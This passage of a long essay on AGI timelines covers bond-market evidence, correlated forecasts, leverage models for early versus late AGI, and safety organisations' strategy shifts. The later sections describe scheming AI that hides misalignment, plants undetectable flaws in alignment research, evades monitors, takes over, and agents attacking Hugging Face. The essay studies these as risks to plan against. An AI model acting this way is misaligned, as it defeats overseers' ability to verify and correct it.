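Taken literally, the theory implies that an average release made investors expect 0.049 percentage points less growth a year. (With a σ of 0.5, a fall of about 0.1 points in yields means half as large a fall in expected growth.) Over 30 releases this would add up to about 1.5 points, or most of a normal 2% growth rate. It's hard to believe that three years of AI progress made investors so much more pessimistic about growth. The same fall in yields could also mean that each release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such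 as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points, but that would also be a strange response to faster progress.

Investors could also believe in AGI without pushing up bond yields for other reasons. If AI makes the owners of companies rich and takes away other people's wages, workers may save more and put the money in safe bonds. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, includes an abstract describing a model in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Uncertainty about the future can also make people save more. Andrews and Farboodi add that AI could improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

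*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) had raised another problem, which is that different kinds of economic growth can affect saving differently. If growth mostly means more of what people already buy, an extra dollar in the future is worth less to them, so they have less reason to save. But if it means goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people may want to save for them.

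*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes it harder to connect the bond movements to AGI at all. Björkegren added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The technology is similar in both cases, and Metaculus forecasts moved in similar ways. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and those that pushed it back. The yield changes may reflect investors' views about who will profit from AI, or other news on the same dates.

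Investors who are sure that AGI is near might still not bet on it. They could bet that long-term bonds will fall in value, but they would lose money while they waited if rates stayed low. Anyone who expects human extinction has no reason to make the bet, because they would not be alive to collect. Low interest rates are therefore only modest evidence against AGI by 2028, and the falls in rates around model releases are not evidence for it.

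### How independent the early forecasts are

A long list of people who expect AGI soon can look more persuasive than it should. If ten forecasters make separate mistakes, most of those mistakes cancel out in the average. If they share sources and assumptions, they tend to be wrong in the same direction. For n equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of c, the average is worth as much as

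n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

Many of the forecasts of early AGI depend on the same data. Scott Alexander relies on METR's time horizons when he argues on Astral Codex Ten for a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, and he refers readers to the AI Futures Project for work on self-improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland also relied heavily on time horizons until August 2026, so any flaw in METR's tasks would affect all three forecasts.

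The problem became worse in November, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Christiano all drew on METR's study of Anthropic. They also couldn't check the study independently, because of Anthropic's redactions. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2028 a 20% chance, then reads a study whose result is twice as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. They should raise that chance to 33%. Five independent studies of that strength should raise it to 89%. But five forecasters who have all read the same study provide only that study's evidence, plus whatever their own judgement adds.

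Forecasters also defer to each other, as Kokotajlo did to Lifland and Greenblatt when he estimated how fast uplift was growing. This is a sensible way to make each forecast more accurate, but it makes later agreement among the three less informative. Metaculus users can see the community's forecast, and some probably move their own forecasts towards it.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Company staff have inside information, but people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company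 or a safety organisation, and those who don't are more likely to leave. A survey of such a group would find short timelines even if the group's work had produced no evidence for them.

Incentives can also push a whole group's forecasts in one direction. Company leaders and safety organisations can both benefit from predictions that AGI will arrive soon, while an academic who has dismissed AGI as hype for years would be embarrassed to change sides. Sceptics also share habits of thought, such as expecting new technology to arrive late, so their forecasts aren't independent of one another either.

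Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that opinion was pessimistic in October 2025 but had swung the other way by the end of the year, as programmers tried new coding agents. He thinks the mood has risen and fallen since 2021 partly for reasons unrelated to the technology. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, rose quickly throughout. If people lengthen and shorten their timelines together while measured progress continues at the same pace, they are probably reacting partly to each other.

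Agreement would mean more if people reached it from different evidence. A study like METR's, conducted at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would help, especially if the company let outsiders see the measurements. So would forecasts of one carefully defined event, such as the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, written down before the forecasters discussed it. Anthropic could also test whether the evidence persuades sceptics by showing the redacted pages to several economists and academic computer scientists who expect AGI after 2040, and having each of them record a forecast before and after reading. If most of them separately moved their dates to before 2030, that would be much stronger evidence than further updates from forecasters who already know and cite one another.

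## How a deadline should change a plan, in theory

People have to choose degrees, research topics and budgets before forecasters agree on when AGI will arrive. One way to allow for this uncertainty is to discount each project's value by the chance that AGI arrives before the project pays off. Toby Ord, a philosopher who expects AI progress to slow, applies this discount to writing a book in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by the research group Forethought. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including planning, writing and publication. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By transformative AI he means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

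This discount changes fewer plans than one might expect. Suppose a project is worthless if AGI comes before it is finished, and the alternative produces its benefits immediately. The project is then worth choosing only if, when finished, it would be at least 1/(1 − p) times as good as the alternative, where p is the chance that AGI comes first. That is 1.25 times if p is 20%, and only twice if p is 50%. Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should still choose it about half the time, because a best option is often several times better than the next one. Anyone who thinks a near date should overturn most long plans needs a further argument, usually one about leverage.

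### Why an early date might deserve extra weight

Leverage is how much more one unit of work achieves if AGI comes early than if it comes late. If AGI arrives in 2028, only people who are already working on the problem or who start very soon can make it safer. If it arrives in 2040, governments and people now at school will have had years to work on it, and one researcher's work in 2027 will be a small part of the total.

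Multiplier's 2026 blog post *Timelines to what?* gives a second reason, taken from Ryan Greenblatt. People can aim their work better at a near date because they know which companies, techniques and political leaders are likely to matter. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that someone who prepares for early AGI and is wrong usually has time to make a new plan, while someone who wrongly prepares for late AGI does not.

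Multiplier works through the example of someone who wants to influence AI policy and is considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036. The post uses Greenblatt's rough estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then weights each period for leverage.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight for leverage | Share after weighting |
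|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The student gives up any influence before 2029 in return for 40% more influence over the following eight years. Without the weights, that means losing 15 points and gaining 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth taking. With the weights, the student loses 44 points and gains about 17. The unweighted choice was close, so any early weight above 1.2 would have reversed it. The weight of 3 comes from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post, its weights may be totally wrong.

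Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* uses the leverage argument to urge people who fear that superintelligence is a year or two away to switch to AI safety now. She says 2027 could be their last chance to make a difference, though she accepts that there may be more time. A deadline that close is a good reason to hurry for someone who can be useful within months, but a weaker one for someone who would need three years of training first, because they would miss it anyway.

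### Choosing between a slow project and a quick one

Suppose there is a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and someone has to choose between two projects. The slow one, such as founding a new research field, is worth 10 if AGI comes after 2028 and nothing if it comes earlier. The quick one, such as improving the security of present models, is worth 4 if AGI comes early. It is worth only 2 if AGI comes late, because by then companies may be using very different systems. The expected values are

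slow project = 0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × 10 = 6.5

quick project = 0.35 × 4 + 0.65 × 2 = 2.7

The slow project is clearly better. But if results count k times as much when AGI comes early, the quick project is worth 1.4k + 1.3, which exceeds the slow project's 6.5 only when k is above about 3.7. For any probability p of early AGI, the quick project is better when k is greater than 2(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Slow project | Quick project, before leverage | Quick project wins when k exceeds |
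|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 35% | 6.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 67% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

If k is 4, someone who shares Erdil's forecast for the period before 2029, about 20%, should choose the slow project, and someone who shares Kokotajlo's, above 50%, should choose the quick one, though neither forecaster regarded the gap between them as huge. Without any extra weight for leverage, Kokotajlo's probability would justify the quick project only if it was above two thirds.

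The result also depends on what happens to each project if the guessed date is wrong. The slow project might still have value if AGI interrupts it. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This works only if those systems are trustworthy enough to do the research and people still have time to use the results.

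The quick project might do harm if AGI comes late, for instance if its supporters announced a date and nobody listened to them after it passed. But the same person might be able to finish the quick project, see that AGI hasn't arrived, and then start the slow one.

| Change to the example, with a 35% chance of early AGI | Quick project wins when k exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.7 |
| The unfinished slow project is worth 1 if AGI comes early | 5.0 |
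| The quick project is worth −3 instead of 2 if AGI comes late | 6.0 |
| The slow project can start after the quick one and still be worth 7 | 0.5 |

The last change has by far the largest effect. If AGI comes late, doing both projects in turn is worth 2 + 7 = 9, nearly as much as starting the slow one immediately. The expected value of doing the quick one first is then 7.25 even without any leverage, compared with 6.5. This remains the better order as long as waiting reduces the slow project's value by less than about 42%. A person facing this choice should therefore ask how much value the slow project would lose if delayed. A book can probably wait a year, but a place on a training programme or a chance to found an institution may not be available again.

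### Which kinds of work to do first

In July 2014, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when people should do different kinds of work on risks that could destroy humanity's future. Experts in a then-recent survey had given a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so he was planning for a wait of 25 to 35 years.

Ord's reason for delaying work is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, and a researcher who starts decades early may study the wrong risk or solve a problem others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

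Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a movement's course helps more before it has gone far the wrong way, and people who acquire a skill early can use it for longer. An hour spent recruiting early could produce a hundred hours of work later, because the recruits will bring in others. He also gave "serial depth" as a reason to start early, though he was least sure of it. Some research has many stages that must be done one after another, however many people work on it. He concluded that people should mostly set direction and build up resources at first, and leave most specific research until later.

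If AGI is a year or two away, the same reasoning supports nearly the opposite advice. Researchers can study systems close to the ones that matter, so nearsightedness is a smaller problem, and growth has little time to help. Money invested at a real return of 3% takes about 23 years to double, and after two years it pays for only 6% more work. There may no longer be time for research with many successive stages. Someone who accepted Ord's argument in 2014, and still does, should switch from recruiting to direct work if they now expect AGI in 2028.

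### How much more early work is worth

Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to calculate the leverage in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared AI that arrives "soon" (within 20 years) with AI that arrives "later" (in the 50 years after that).

His argument starts from not knowing how hard it will be to make AI safe. If the problem could need ten researchers or ten thousand, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total work, and the benefit of one more unit is proportional to 1 divided by that total. If early AGI gets a tenth as much work as late AGI, one more unit is worth ten times as much in the early case. This gives

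v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

S stands for soon and L for later. For each case, v is the value of one more unit of work now, p is the probability of facing that case, n is how relevant present work will be to it, and r is the total work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median factors were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Multiplying these made work aimed at AI arriving soon worth about 3.3 times as much as work aimed at AI arriving later. Nearly all of the advantage came from the total work factor, and individual estimates of it ranged from 1.4 to 30.

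That model assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Adding 1% to the total now then leaves it 1% higher whenever AI arrives, so the later case loses its disadvantage. The value of extra work depends instead on how much people have already done, because one more unit is a larger share of a smaller total. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, a modest advantage for later. He thought the truth lay between the two models and that they only weakly favoured more attention to AI arriving soon.

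The first model also gives a rough value of k for the choice between the two projects. If total work on AI safety grows by a fraction g each year, it will be (1 + g)^8 times as large in 2036 as in 2028. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that has supplied many AI safety researchers, at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, k is between 2.1 and 6.0 if present work is equally relevant at both dates. The quick project needs a k of at least 3.7, which corresponds to growth of about 18% a year. Two people who agree on the 35% and on what each project achieves can therefore reasonably choose differently.

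### When early work has less leverage

The leverage argument assumes that people can still affect what happens if AGI comes early. Suppose a given amount of work always improves the odds of a good outcome by the same small proportion. The work then raises the probability of a good outcome in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the probability without that work. This effect is largest when q is 50%.

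If q, the chance that AGI goes well, is 90% for late AGI and 50% for early AGI, the same work does 2.8 times as much good in the early case. If q is only 1% for early AGI, the work does about a ninth as much good there as in the late case. According to Delaney, people who think AI is fairly safe should expect most of the danger to come from an unusually early arrival, while people who think disaster is very likely may do better to prepare for a late arrival, where there is more hope. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi in November that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone built it in 2027. That could mean a 30% chance of success, in which case one person's work still matters a lot, or a 1% chance, in which case it hardly matters.

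The value of success may also depend on the date. In Forethought's analysis, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future would otherwise go well. They each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated 2035 highest, about 30% better than 2027 on Taylor's figures and 50% better on MacAskill's. They feared that a few people could more easily seize power if automation came sooner, and thought authoritarian countries were more likely to lead in AI if it came much later.

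On those figures, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point if the date is 2035 would have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if the date is 2027 to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could probably do that. They don't put much weight on the numbers, and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

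Preparing for an early date also has downsides that last if the date passes without AGI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says most people treat a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt similarly worried that focusing too confidently on AI arriving soon could make it harder to get attention for the more likely case in which it came later. But he thought the fear of looking silly was already keeping people from working on the early case, so on balance he wanted more of that work.

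People can also run out of money or miss the chance to learn. A foundation that spends everything by 2028 can't pay for research in 2032. Arvind Narayanan said in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), that getting rich quickly may be the right response if AI will replace all present work within a few years. He expects AI mostly to make people more capable, in which case, he said, now is the best time to build skills. Someone who stops training because of a 2028 deadline could lack both savings and qualifications in 2035, when both might still be useful.

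### What one person should do and what a field should do

A person usually has to choose one project, but a field can divide its people among several. If each team added to one kind of work contributes less than the team before it, the field should usually fund more than one kind, even when one looks much better than the others.

Suppose ten teams choose between the slow and quick projects, with a 35% chance of early AGI and no extra weight for leverage. The first slow team adds its full expected value of 6.5, and the first quick team adds 2.7. The second team on each kind of project adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on, which matches Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns. The best division is seven slow teams and three quick ones, worth 21.8 in total, while ten slow teams would be worth 19.0. If results count twice as much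 when AGI comes early, the best division is six slow teams and four quick ones.

So the right choice for one team depends on what the others are doing. If ten teams have already chosen slow projects, an eleventh would add only 0.6 by joining them but 2.7 by starting the first quick one. But the leverage argument is strong only while few people act on it, because quick projects stop being neglected if everyone who hears the argument moves to them.

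People disagree about whether the AI safety field has already gone too far in that direction. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says the field is strongly hedged against early AI and may even be betting on it, while governments do far too little to prepare. Multiplier's post argues for more weight on early dates but leaves open whether the field's present division of effort is far off. Neither piece gives the number of people working towards each date, and without it, it's hard to tell a newcomer which kind of work is short of people.

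Forethought's advice also depends on what a person has to offer. If AI automates its own research by 2027, there will be too few people who understand the problem and too little time to train more, so experienced researchers should focus on short timelines. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. MacAskill and Taylor think funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, when there will be more organisations to support and perhaps AI researchers to hire. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a dictatorship, may have the most influence if AGI takes more than ten years to arrive.

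Ord argued in 2026 for a portfolio of work that would be useful whether AGI arrived the next year or after 2040, because he is very unsure when it will come. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Each person wouldn't have to prepare for every date. He thinks people who can be useful immediately should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or train a generation of students should take it, even though AGI might come first. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away part of their income. By 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined, and he thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone.

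Mowshowitz's test on thezvi is stricter, because a plan must be ready for AGI in 2027 and have a fallback if it comes later. Neither of the invented projects clearly passes on its own. The slow one achieves nothing if AGI comes early, and the quick one passes only if its team has something useful to do afterwards.

The test works better for a whole government, company or field than for each project inside it. A seven-year research programme fails the first half of the test, but it could be the fallback that a wider plan needs to pass the second half. A government would fail the test if it had only such programmes, or only emergency measures for 2027. For an individual, the useful part of the test is the fallback. For example, someone planning to take a year away from a degree to work on AI safety can first ask whether the university will hold their place.

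### When the plan changes the date

Some plans aim to change the date of AGI, which the calculations above treat as something people can only guess at. These plans are possible because companies decide how fast to develop AI and governments can restrict them. Christiano's proposal to pause algorithmic research is one example.

Delaying AGI makes slow work more valuable. Suppose ten unrelated slow projects are each worth 10 only if AGI comes late, and a campaign could lower the chance of early AGI from 35% to 25%. Each project's expected value would rise from 6.5 to 7.5, so a successful campaign would add 10 in total. The quick project offered 2.7, so the campaign is the better choice if its chance of success is above 27%, even before counting any disasters that the delay would prevent. People who care most about long-term research may have good reason to support urgent political work.

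Publishing a forecast can also change when AGI arrives. Suppose a company would lose 10 if a rival built AGI first, and could prevent this by rushing, but would lose 2 to extra accidents and expense. If it sees a 10% chance that the rival will succeed soon, its expected loss from not rushing is 1, so rushing isn't worth it. If a convincing forecast raises that chance to 35%, the expected loss is 3.5 and the company rushes. The rival reads the same forecast and rushes too. Forethought notes that investing in the leading AI companies is most valuable if AGI comes soon, so a forecast that persuades investors that it will also helps those companies buy more chips.

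The same forecast could persuade a government to slow development. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on Patel's podcast that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty to make superintelligence go well. Such a treaty becomes harder to reach if American politicians use a near date to present AI development as a race against China. If both governments see superintelligence as a shared danger, a near date gives them a reason to negotiate quickly.

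A forecaster who expects to be influential should allow for these reactions. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2028 would be 20% if nobody believed it was coming, and that racing adds half a percentage point for each percentage point of probability people assign to it. If the forecaster publishes 20% and everyone believes it, the true chance becomes 30%. The only forecast that would stay correct is 40%, because 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%. If the chance would instead be 50% without any reaction, and public alarm subtracts half a point for each point people assign, the forecast that stays correct is about 33%.

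These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which reaction would be stronger for a real forecast. The forecaster can still publish two probabilities, one that assumes no deliberate slowdown and one that includes the reactions they expect. A student choosing a degree needs the one that includes reactions. A government deciding whether to slow development needs the other, because a forecast that already assumes government action could persuade it that it doesn't need to act.

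## How organisations changed their research and strategy

Several AI safety organisations have published their reasons for changing their plans as they came to expect powerful AI sooner. Most cut back research that might take decades to produce useful results and moved towards studying current models, influencing governments, or preparing for AI to do the research.

### A four-year deadline at OpenAI

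OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, set one of the first explicit deadlines. It announced a team to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, or by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

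The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. It would first develop a training method that worked even on tasks too hard for people to judge, for example by having one AI help evaluate another. It would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, it would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check whether its tests detected them.

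OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months later, when both leaders left. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. The promise covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would be only 2% of the company's total if that total grew tenfold. The team's end is weak evidence about whether its research plan could have worked, but it is a good reason not to assume that a company will deliver the safety budget it announces.

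OpenAI broadened its 2023 plan for an automated researcher to cover AI research in general. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

### Setting aside long-run research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on the technical side of alignment for most of its history. In late 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI started to scale its research back. It turned to policy and public communication in 2023. Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, explained the decision in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and gave the main aim as an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter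 than people. Duleba (2024) stated the aim more bluntly in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, writing that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

MIRI hired communications staff and technical governance researchers, who study questions such as how to enforce an agreement. It continued some alignment research at a lower priority. One colleague disagreed in Bourgon's post, arguing that MIRI was still best at research. This person wanted work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from new regulation in the next one to three years.

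Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, planned for a much nearer date. In January 2025, Hobbhahn (2025), in *What’s the short timeline plan?*, imagined an AI company that fully believed it would build AGI by 2027. The company would follow his plan as long as it caused no more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn thought it had to achieve at least two things:

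- By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must protect its model weights and research secrets well enough to stop most attacks by the best state hackers.
- The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming successfully, meaning that it must not work against its developers in ways they fail to detect or stop.

Hobbhahn's highest priorities follow from these conditions. He thinks companies should keep models' written reasoning readable and honest, even if that doubles the cost of ordinary use and makes high-stakes use five times as expensive. They should monitor that reasoning and the models' actions, and develop "control", a set of procedures for safely getting useful work from a model that is assumed to be scheming. They should also study how scheming develops, build better tests and improve security. He compared these measures to adding brakes to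 a car before anyone has thought about seat belts or airbags.

He gave lower priority to understanding models' internal workings and to methods for supervising AI smarter than its supervisors. He wanted that work to continue, but thought it was too risky to rely on solving the fundamentals first with two or three years left. He also suggested that researchers might do better to write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out later than to run experiments themselves, though he hadn't thought this through.

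Hobbhahn admitted that the plan was inconsistent in places. A company that won't pause for more than three months may also refuse to pay five times as much for readable reasoning. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that his first condition was also hard to meet.

### Handing alignment research to AI

OpenAI's team and Hobbhahn both expected AI to do most of the alignment research, because people might not have time to do it themselves. If making superintelligence safe would take today's researchers 30 years and AGI is two years away, people working alone would finish about 7% of the job by then. AI researchers working 100 times as fast for the last three months would add 25 years of progress, almost enough to finish it. Hobbhahn hoped for the equivalent of 100 years of human safety research in less than a year.

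But if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the last three months would add only a little over two years of progress. Checking the results is the work people most need to keep doing themselves, because they don't yet know whether they can trust the AI.

The hardest problem with the plan is that developers need to trust the AI researcher before it has found a reliable way to tell whether an AI is trustworthy. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that a very capable AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer had to. Passing a test would then be weak evidence that the AI was aligned. Control could help with tasks such as writing code, where people can check the output, but it would help less with a new theory of alignment, since a scheming AI could put a mistake in it that no reviewer would find.

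Small risks also add up if each AI helps to align the next. If every step had an independent 5% chance of a failure that nobody noticed, all ten steps in a series of ten would succeed about 60% of the time. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks this will probably take more than a year.

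Another assumption is that AI will be good at the kind of research alignment needs. Alignment raises philosophical questions, such as what it means for an AI to share someone's values, and models were still weak at judging philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. This problem came up in an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slower route to superintelligence. One of the plan's writers said that people should mostly hand these questions to AI once it is capable enough. He agreed that making AI philosophically competent might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

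A company must also choose to use its automated researchers for safety, when the same systems could probably make AI more capable and bring in money sooner. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team but didn't provide it. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have far more reason to use its chips for something else.

Kokotajlo would hand much of the alignment research to AI even on a slow and careful schedule, because he doubts that people alone could finish it in ten years. He hopes that in ten years developers could build AI researchers of about human ability that really are aligned, and that a billion of them thinking 100 times as fast as people could finish the job in a few more years. Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI also think alignment is difficult, but they conclude that people shouldn't attempt it until they have found ways to make human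 beings smarter, which would require stopping AI development for a very long time.

Critics of Anthropic have started calling its approach "Handoverism" because they think it will end with people handing power over to AI. Mowshowitz objects on thezvi that the name gives the company too much credit, because he thinks it has no plan.

### Trying to get more time

Hobbhahn assumed that governments wouldn't act in time. One reader of his post replied that this assumption ruled out much of the work that might persuade them to act, such as demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to officials and preparing proposals for them to use in a crisis. The reader pointed out that governments sometimes change course suddenly, as the United States did on surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

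The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on *AI 2040*, a plan in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the plan a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on *AI 2040* when the group released it in July.

In Kokotajlo's summary of the agreement, countries would avoid intelligence explosions and AI companies would publish nearly everything about their research. These measures would let other companies and countries catch up, which he wants because he fears a monopoly on powerful AI. The agreement should also be reversible. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, countries could race with 10 or 100 times as much as before. To prevent this, they would destroy the data centres built since signing.

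The group thinks inspectors could verify such an agreement, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. It expects the equipment to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The politics look much harder, and the group gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. On those figures, the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe is about 4% to 17%.

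The plan may also come too late. In the July interview, Kokotajlo discussed a president making the decision in 2028 or 2029. If his group's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is right, the intelligence explosion that the agreement is meant to prevent could begin before anyone signs it. Kokotajlo suggests an earlier start, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. He thinks the American regulation would slow China anyway, because much of China's progress builds on American work.

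Some companies have begun to slow their own work. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, midway through METR's study of Anthropic. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

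Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on future models, though the model can do safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company took three months to build each model and made no progress while it waited, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could carry on with the previous model. The current rule therefore gives people a little time to examine a model but won't slow the company much.

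A six-week delay could still hurt Anthropic, because Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may not slow the industry at all, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also objected to Amodei's proposed law, saying that Amodei had ignored the danger of giving officials the power to stop AI and that large companies would end up writing the rules to suit themselves.

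OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has improved and asked other companies to do the same, as a way to measure the pace of AI progress, according to thezvi. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Outsiders could use these figures to compare companies, but the figures wouldn't reflect improvements made after a model has learned to predict text, including those from reinforcement learning.

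### The argument over narrowing

80,000 Hours, which mainly provides career advice, announced on 20 March 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that the organisation would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and less to build the wider effective altruism community. It kept its old articles online and put more effort into recruiting people for AI jobs and explaining the risks of AI.

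The organisation called this a bet that might fail, and said other subjects would become more neglected as a result. It hoped that new groups would take up some of them, such as career advice on preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a newcomer to effective altruism, accepted that the decision might be right but complained about a lack of consultation. The post said roughly 80% of new material would be about AGI.

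Another critic said that 80,000 Hours had in effect declared the search for the most important problems finished. Koehler, who works there, replied that organisations have always had to choose an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That's true, but they can also say in advance when they would drop that goal. A commenter called untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation had said it would look for signs that its strategy was going wrong, but it gave no figures, which made it easier to keep postponing the decision.

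The harshest criticism came from people who reject the premise that AGI is near. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, written in late 2025, called it highly probable that AI investment was a bubble. It argued that AI had little practical use for businesses and that optimists relied on artificial benchmarks. It said that when the bubble burst, people who had expected AGI soon should question how they had come to believe it. It predicted that many would instead find a way to claim they had been right, or choose a later date.

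A year later, the claim about business looked much weaker because the leading AI companies had earned more than *AI 2027* predicted. A crash would also be a poor test of AGI timelines. Investors can overpay for a technology that works, and share prices could fall because competition between AI companies reduced their profits. But the warning about excuses is useful whatever happens to investment, and people can act on it now by writing down what would change their minds.

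One commenter replied that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade would justify focusing on AI safety, because effective altruism had only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year for the work. If that work is useless in the other 90% of cases, it has to do more than ten times as much good as the alternative in the 10% where transformative AI arrives. That's plausible for the first few hundred people working on a problem that could kill everyone, but less plausible for someone joining once thousands are already working on it.

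Others answered that the work could do harm. Some safety advocates want the United States to race ahead of China and others want everyone to stop, so they can't all be making things better. A pause could also hold back useful AI that would never have become dangerous. These objections mean that a 10% chance of AGI can't justify every project described as preparation for it, though they don't show that effective altruists should ignore AI.

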